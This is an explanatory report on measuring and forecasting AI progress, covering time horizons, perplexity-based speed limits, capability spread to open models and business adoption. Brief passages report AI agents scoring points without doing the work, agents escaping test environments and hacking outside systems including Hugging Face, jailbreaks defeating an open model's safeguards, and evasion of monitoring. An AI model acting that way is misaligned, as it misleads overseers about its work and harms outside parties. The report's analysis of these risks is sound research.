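Horizons have grown fast. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The seven months in the title is the older, long-run doubling time, or a little over threefold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most results fell within the earlier margins of error. Metavert's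 *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a range from 104 to 158. That is about sevenfold growth a year, with a range from fivefold to elevenfold.

However, METR can no longer track the trend. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by October it had not published horizons for several of the newest models. If the horizon had kept doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6, it would have reached around 60 hours by early December. Long tasks are also harder to score. METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent illegitimate because the agent had earned the points without properly doing the work.

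METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for someone who knows the project. In other fields, METR found similar growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Which score for which decision

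The success rate a planner should care about depends on the consequences of failure. In the example, a manager could give the agent a two-hour task, spend 15 minutes checking the result, and redo the task if the result was wrong. That takes 39 minutes of human time on average instead of two hours. Even an eight-hour task with a 50 percent chance of success is worth delegating if checking takes an hour. A hospital that couldn't check each result in time might need a 99 percent success rate, and at that rate the agent's horizon is five minutes.

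An attacker may need only one success. The agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a 32-hour task, so ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. GPT-5's results show that attempts aren't independent, so repeating them helps less than this. But a security agency that planned around the 80 percent horizon would focus on two-hour tasks when it should be worrying about much longer ones.

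Decisions about release and safeguards usually depend on narrower tests, because companies set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities such as helping to make a weapon. An index is a poor substitute because a model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics and coding but not virology, though the index can still prompt a closer look. Anthropic included its own version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. That version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public index's scores, according to *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes.

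Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. If the trend continues from Opus 4.6, AI systems will reach that horizon in January 2027, or between November 2026 and April 2027 across the range of doubling times. The revision may therefore already be due, but METR's tasks can't confirm it. A planner who wants to use this condition needs to fund longer tasks or agree in advance on other evidence.

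The other proposed condition is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic has a similar index, in which Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. It is unclear whether that counts as substantial automation, so the 26 percent may not be comparable to the threshold of one half. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used in the index.

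### Best performance and consistent performance

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) was designed to measure reliability as well. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, collected by starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

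Small error rates can have large effects in long tasks. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 3 percent of its steps, independently each time, has a 54 percent chance of completing 20 steps without one. Agents can complete long tasks partly because they often notice and fix their mistakes. But Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text. For a company that wants AI to read instruments or inspect machinery, this weakness matters more than a record score in mathematics.

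### What people achieve with a capable model

A model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the people using it will succeed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 exam on laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

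The trial is useful evidence against treating an exam result as a forecast of harm, but weaker evidence that AI doesn't help. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis suggested a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models are also about 18 months old, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. A biosecurity agency would have to repeat the trial with today's models to know whether the gap between exam scores and laboratory performance has closed.

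In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That trial is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that in a follow-up, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, while a larger group of new recruits took about 4 percent less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably greater, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance makes such experiments harder to run just as the results are becoming more important. METR later estimated that Anthropic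 was progressing about twice as fast as before, but that estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures on the actual work of the company's researchers. In October, its agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

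In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 had even odds on 12-hour tasks in February, while eight months later OpenAI's agents had slightly worse than even odds on tasks of two to four hours. The models and tests are different, so the results can't be converted exactly. But a gap in this direction is to be expected if real tasks depend on unwritten context and have to satisfy a colleague instead of an automatic marker. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* mentions a similar gap in programming, where maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

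The average also covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex inference code, the software that runs finished models. AI researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". The average therefore depends on which tasks people delegate. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, the overall success rate would be 36 percent. With an even split, it would be 52 percent, even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the increase may come from better choices about what to delegate.

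Agents' uneven abilities also limit how much they can speed up research. If agents did half of the work ten times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole project would go about 1.8 times faster. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, so coming up with ideas may not remain human work for long. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

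A company can also reach a milestone while its agents still fail most of the time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. This is consistent with the announcement because the definition includes human direction and sets no success rate. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a forecast of when it will reach that goal will need to state a success rate to be very informative.

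### Perplexity as a speed limit

Late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed controlling the pace of AI with a measurement taken much earlier in a model's training. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise as safeguards improved. The suggested measure was *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

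Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has two tokens and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

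OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a drop in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take a company five or six months at the new pace and around three years at the old one.

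Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits because it improves when developers find better algorithms as well as when they buy more chips. Researchers can also measure it early and use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure how far AI exceeds human ability, since even fairly early language models predicted the next token better than people. Someone would have to decide what level of perplexity was dangerous by watching which abilities appeared, and so far nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at a given level.

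Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that it misses everything models learn in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

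| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. A limit of 140 on the index would have done the opposite. The commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A regulator tracking only loss would have thought that OpenAI was not making progress.

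Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") explains that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. A company might, for example, move some of its programming data from pretraining to a later stage. A more basic problem is that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its answer a probability of 51 percent and is right 90 percent of the time has a perplexity of 1.97. A model that always gives its answer 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time has a perplexity of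 1.65, which is a better score even though the model is less accurate.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models capable. Such training can reward behaviour that developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

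In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises 52 percent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a range from 35 to 75 percent. If companies did switch and that estimate held for the leading ones, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, from 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about seven. Ivanov isn't sure that the result would carry over, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models. Still, halving the speed would be a large effect for one rule, and a government that needed time to prepare might want it.

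Pachocki proposed "common limits" that use loss together with other measurements, so part of the dispute is about which measurements to add. Kaplan wants a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what people worry about, but they share the problems of the benchmarks above. Tests saturate, models can do well on them without being better at real work, and the full results are available only once the model exists.

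Both companies would also need a way to trust each other's figures. Each measures loss on its own private code, so a loss limit of 0.8 at OpenAI has no known equivalent at Anthropic. They could measure loss on the same text, but a company that trained on it would get a better score, so someone independent might have to hold the text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without such checks, loss curves can show whether a company is speeding up compared with its own past, but not whether it is above or below a limit it shares with its rivals.

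## How fast capabilities spread to other developers and users

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a limit, developers a few months behind them could keep catching up. *Capability spread* is the movement of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. Forecasters express it as a delay that starts when the first system has the capability. The delay can end when a second developer has it, when anyone can download an open-weight model that has it, or when such a model runs on a cheap computer.

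For hacking, these three delays are very different. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's website, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was almost as capable. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar strengths, around the end of August. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on a cheap computer. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would take up 160 gigabytes, while the best gaming cards hold about 32. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough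 for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, by the spring of 2027 a gaming computer will be able to do what Mythos Preview did.

A capability's spread is different from its adoption by firms. Anyone could download the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but free availability clearly didn't lead to heavy use. Adoption also happens without spread, since thousands of firms can pay to use a capability that only one company has.

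### How a capability gets out

Some of the spread would happen even if developers learned nothing from each other. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute will be about a year behind. Actual lags are shorter. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. At the sixfold rate, efficiency gains would take about 16 months to make up that difference, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

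Developers who are behind probably get help from the work of those ahead. A published paper can spare them from repeating failed experiments, and they can distil a stronger model by training their own on its outputs. A thief who copied a model's weights would have its capabilities immediately but would probably not share them, so the capabilities would reach one more developer and not the public. Open release gives everyone the model, and the developer can't take it back. Users can then remove its safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

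Governments can close some of these routes more easily than others, so it matters which ones followers depend on. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

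Blocking distillation would make the lag much longer if the official is right, but only a little longer if the other two are. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for the other two. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so Z.ai is unlikely to have copied that model on a large scale, although it could have learned from American models on general sale. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at what it does and has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone.

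### How far behind are open models?

The newest estimate, dated 3 December, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

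Governments have run their own tests, mostly out of concern about hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same model 70 short hacking tasks and had it attack simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses GLM-5.3 using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from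 hacking tests.

| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| US tests, overall ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
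| US tests, hacking (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK tests, short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK tests, attacks on networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag of open models can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on a public programming benchmark, but they scored 42 and 78 percent on a private one. The two benchmarks test different skills, so training on public questions may not explain the whole difference. A saturated test would show almost no lag. On one mathematics exam, the two models scored 98.6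 and 100.

The gap in ability can also grow when the leaders speed up, even if followers stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to eight points on its index. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, it would have corresponded to only about five. These lags all start when a closed model becomes available to outsiders, though its developer may have had it for months.

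### The adaptation buffer

Someone who forecasts when a capability will first arrive concentrates on the few companies that might develop it first. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk has the same focus. It covers certain closed frontier models and reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Someone who forecasts the capability's spread wants to know how long defenders have before other developers and users get it too.

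Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between the frontier, which costs more and more to reach, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, which gets cheaper every year. Nonproliferation would try to keep such a capability from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking up model weights and adding safeguards. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even controls on real uranium have taken decades of diplomacy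 and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner would use the buffer to build defences. Power and water companies could rework their security, and developers could put the best AI into common security software before attackers had anything similar. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more such work to complement limits on the models themselves. Toner also supports modest delays to open releases, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts lengthen it too, since defenders can start as soon as they clearly see a capability coming.

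Suppose a hospital group needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable systems. Forecasters expect a new hacking capability in January 2028 and an open model with the same capability in June. If the group starts when the first developer announces the capability, it will finish in January 2029, seven months after attackers can download it. To finish in time, it has to start by June 2027, before the capability exists. If the lag between the first model and the open one were 18 months, the group could wait until the middle of 2028. The group needs a forecast of both dates, and an error of a year in either one could leave it exposed.

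### One attacker, slow defences

Some harms require only one successful attacker. Suppose 1,000 people want to release an engineered virus, and an AI gives each of them a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 63 percent. If only ten of them can get the AI, the chance falls to 1 percent. If all 1,000 kept access, other defences would have to cut each person's chance of success a hundredfold to lower the risk as much.

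Some defences also take longer than any buffer seen so far has lasted. Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Toner agrees that one attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She also concedes that the buffer might be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation far better at hacking. But she argues that restrictions can't keep the number of people with access at ten for long, because the cost keeps falling. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

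The choice therefore depends on how long a restriction can last and how long the defence takes to prepare. A five-month buffer helps if software companies can fix the relevant flaws in three months, but it is almost useless if protection requires a new generation of vaccines. In that case, a burdensome restriction that lasted several years could be worth it.

### What happened to the buffer in 2026

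Anthropic deliberately created a buffer by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairs have been slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Publishing a fix can help attackers if users don't have it yet. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

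Z.ai extended the buffer slightly by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended releasing the weights on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers also thought the model was capable. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an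 open model, though behind the leading models.

In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not new types of attack, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

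The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 came out, but the timing doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it. Attackers who buy resold access don't have to wait for an open model, so for them the open-weight lag overstates how long defenders have. The agency's findings support Toner's view that defence can work, since the necessary measures are ordinary and well known. They also support her critics, because many organisations evidently hadn't taken those measures before the attacks.

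### Danger before anything spreads

A forecast of how fast a capability spreads leaves out whatever happens while only one company has it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). One of the victims was Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The danger in that case came from a frontier developer, and if open models had lagged further behind the frontier, Hugging Face would have had a weaker model to defend itself with.

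The measured lag could also look reassuringly stable while a company automated its own research and kept the results to itself. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Someone worried about takeover, or about a small group using AI to seize power, needs to know when the capability will first exist inside a company, because defenders may have no buffer after that date.

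## Adoption and economic effects

A labour ministry has more time to respond than someone guarding against takeover, because an AI used only inside the company that built it doesn't put accountants elsewhere out of work. The ministry needs to know both *adoption breadth*, the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and *adoption intensity*, how much of their work it does. An accountancy firm where one partner sometimes uses a chatbot to edit an email counts as much towards breadth as a firm where AI agents prepare every tax return.

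### What counts as using AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said they had rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This is the main official estimate of business AI use and one of the lowest estimates available.

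Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the wording of the survey question. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. About 9 percent of firms were using AI in mid-2025 by the old definition. Anyone who joins the two series will see adoption nearly double within a few months, probably in large part because of the new wording.

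The Bureau's figure also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the same survey by firm size and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. A ministry concerned with workers should prefer the weighted figure.

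Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms were using AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with measures from the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. McKinsey found regular use at nearly nine in ten organisations, but more than a third of its respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp counts the businesses in its transaction data that paid for an AI product during the month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that, by Ramp's measure, more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and a business that uses only free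 chatbots doesn't count as an adopter.

Surveys of workers show higher AI adoption than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives figures for November 2025, when about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work and about 18 percent of firms reported using any AI. Some of the gap arises because large firms employ so many people. Some employees may also use chatbots without the knowledge of the person who fills in their firm's Census form.

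| Measure of breadth | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, any function (Kent Applied) | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees (Willison) | to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US firms, weighted by employees (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals, generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | about 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data, paid for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 55.9% |
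| Firms in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | published early 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey (Benaich) | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

None of these figures measures how much work AI does. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 57 percent of American adults said someone in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5 percent said they had used it instead of hiring a person. The 4.5 percent figure is closer to what a labour ministry wants to know.

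Firms' expectations have become quite accurate at predicting what share of them will be using AI a few months later. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with later results. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Expectations were less accurate in 2023, when firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months, a little below the 24.6 percent of early October.

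Intensity of use is harder to forecast than breadth and depends more on how good AI becomes. Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of American working hours generative AI would assist. The estimate for 2024 was 3.35 percent. The median forecast for 2030 was 10.1 percent, or 24.2 percent if AI progress is rapid. For 2050 it was 40 percent, or 62 percent with rapid progress. Almost every firm might be using AI in both 2050 scenarios, even though the share of hours assisted is about one and a half times as large with rapid progress.

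### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think planners should pay far more attention to adoption than to the arrival of AGI. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote in 2025, makes an argument with four steps:

1. AI affects the economy only when people put it to use.
2. Productive use requires other changes: products designed for each industry, trained workers, reorganised companies, and laws and norms that allow it.
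3. Those changes take decades.
4. So no level of capability will have sudden effects, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI is not a reason for anyone to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had exploded, and the weapon changed world politics almost at once. They argue that people could disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and that its effects would not be as immediate. Some commentators called OpenAI's o3 a form of AGI in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reasonable under some definitions, but they expected such a system to fail badly at many real jobs.

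Narayanan and Kapoor also object to definitions based on outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the AI can determine. Workers would also move to tasks that AI hadn't yet taken over as automation made other tasks cheap. They therefore advise businesses to test AI products carefully before relying on them and governments to help existing AI spread safely.

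The premise that AI must be used before it affects the economy is true almost by definition for productivity, but it holds less well for jobs. A company that expects agents to do junior analysts' work next year may stop hiring junior analysts now. Building a data centre also adds to GDP before the centre is in use.

The second premise is right about some uses and wrong about others. An employee who wants help with a report needs only a browser, which may be why individual use was ahead of firms' reported use. Replacing an insurer's claims department requires access to its records, new procedures for disputed claims, and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues fits this distinction, since 69 percent of firms used AI but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

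### Will it take decades?

Electrification is the usual precedent. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and the bigger gains came when they rearranged their factories around a separate motor for each machine. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts, some of which draw on this history. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put electricity's delay at about 30 years. Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

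AI has already reached that halfway point by Ramp's measure, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, but not by the Census measure. If the Census share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year as it has since November 2025, it will reach half in late 2029. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach half in mid-2028. In either case, AI would have spread much faster than electricity did, but a business that has bought a few subscriptions hasn't necessarily reorganised its work.

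National statistics still show little sign of a boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* contrasts this with software developers' reports that coding agents make them 5 to 10 times faster. Both could be true, because if a task takes up 1 percent of a country's working hours, doing it ten times faster frees only 0.9 percent of the country's total. But METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt such reports, since developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

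Aggregate productivity data would probably miss a modest benefit from AI. If AI assists with 5 percent of working hours and saves a fifth of that time, productivity rises by about 1 percent in total. Spread over three years, that gain is smaller than the normal yearly variation in the data. The data are evidence against a large effect so far, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI can do a whole job.

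Employment data are no clearer. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was largely unrelated to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Other factors, such as weaker demand, may have caused part of the fall.

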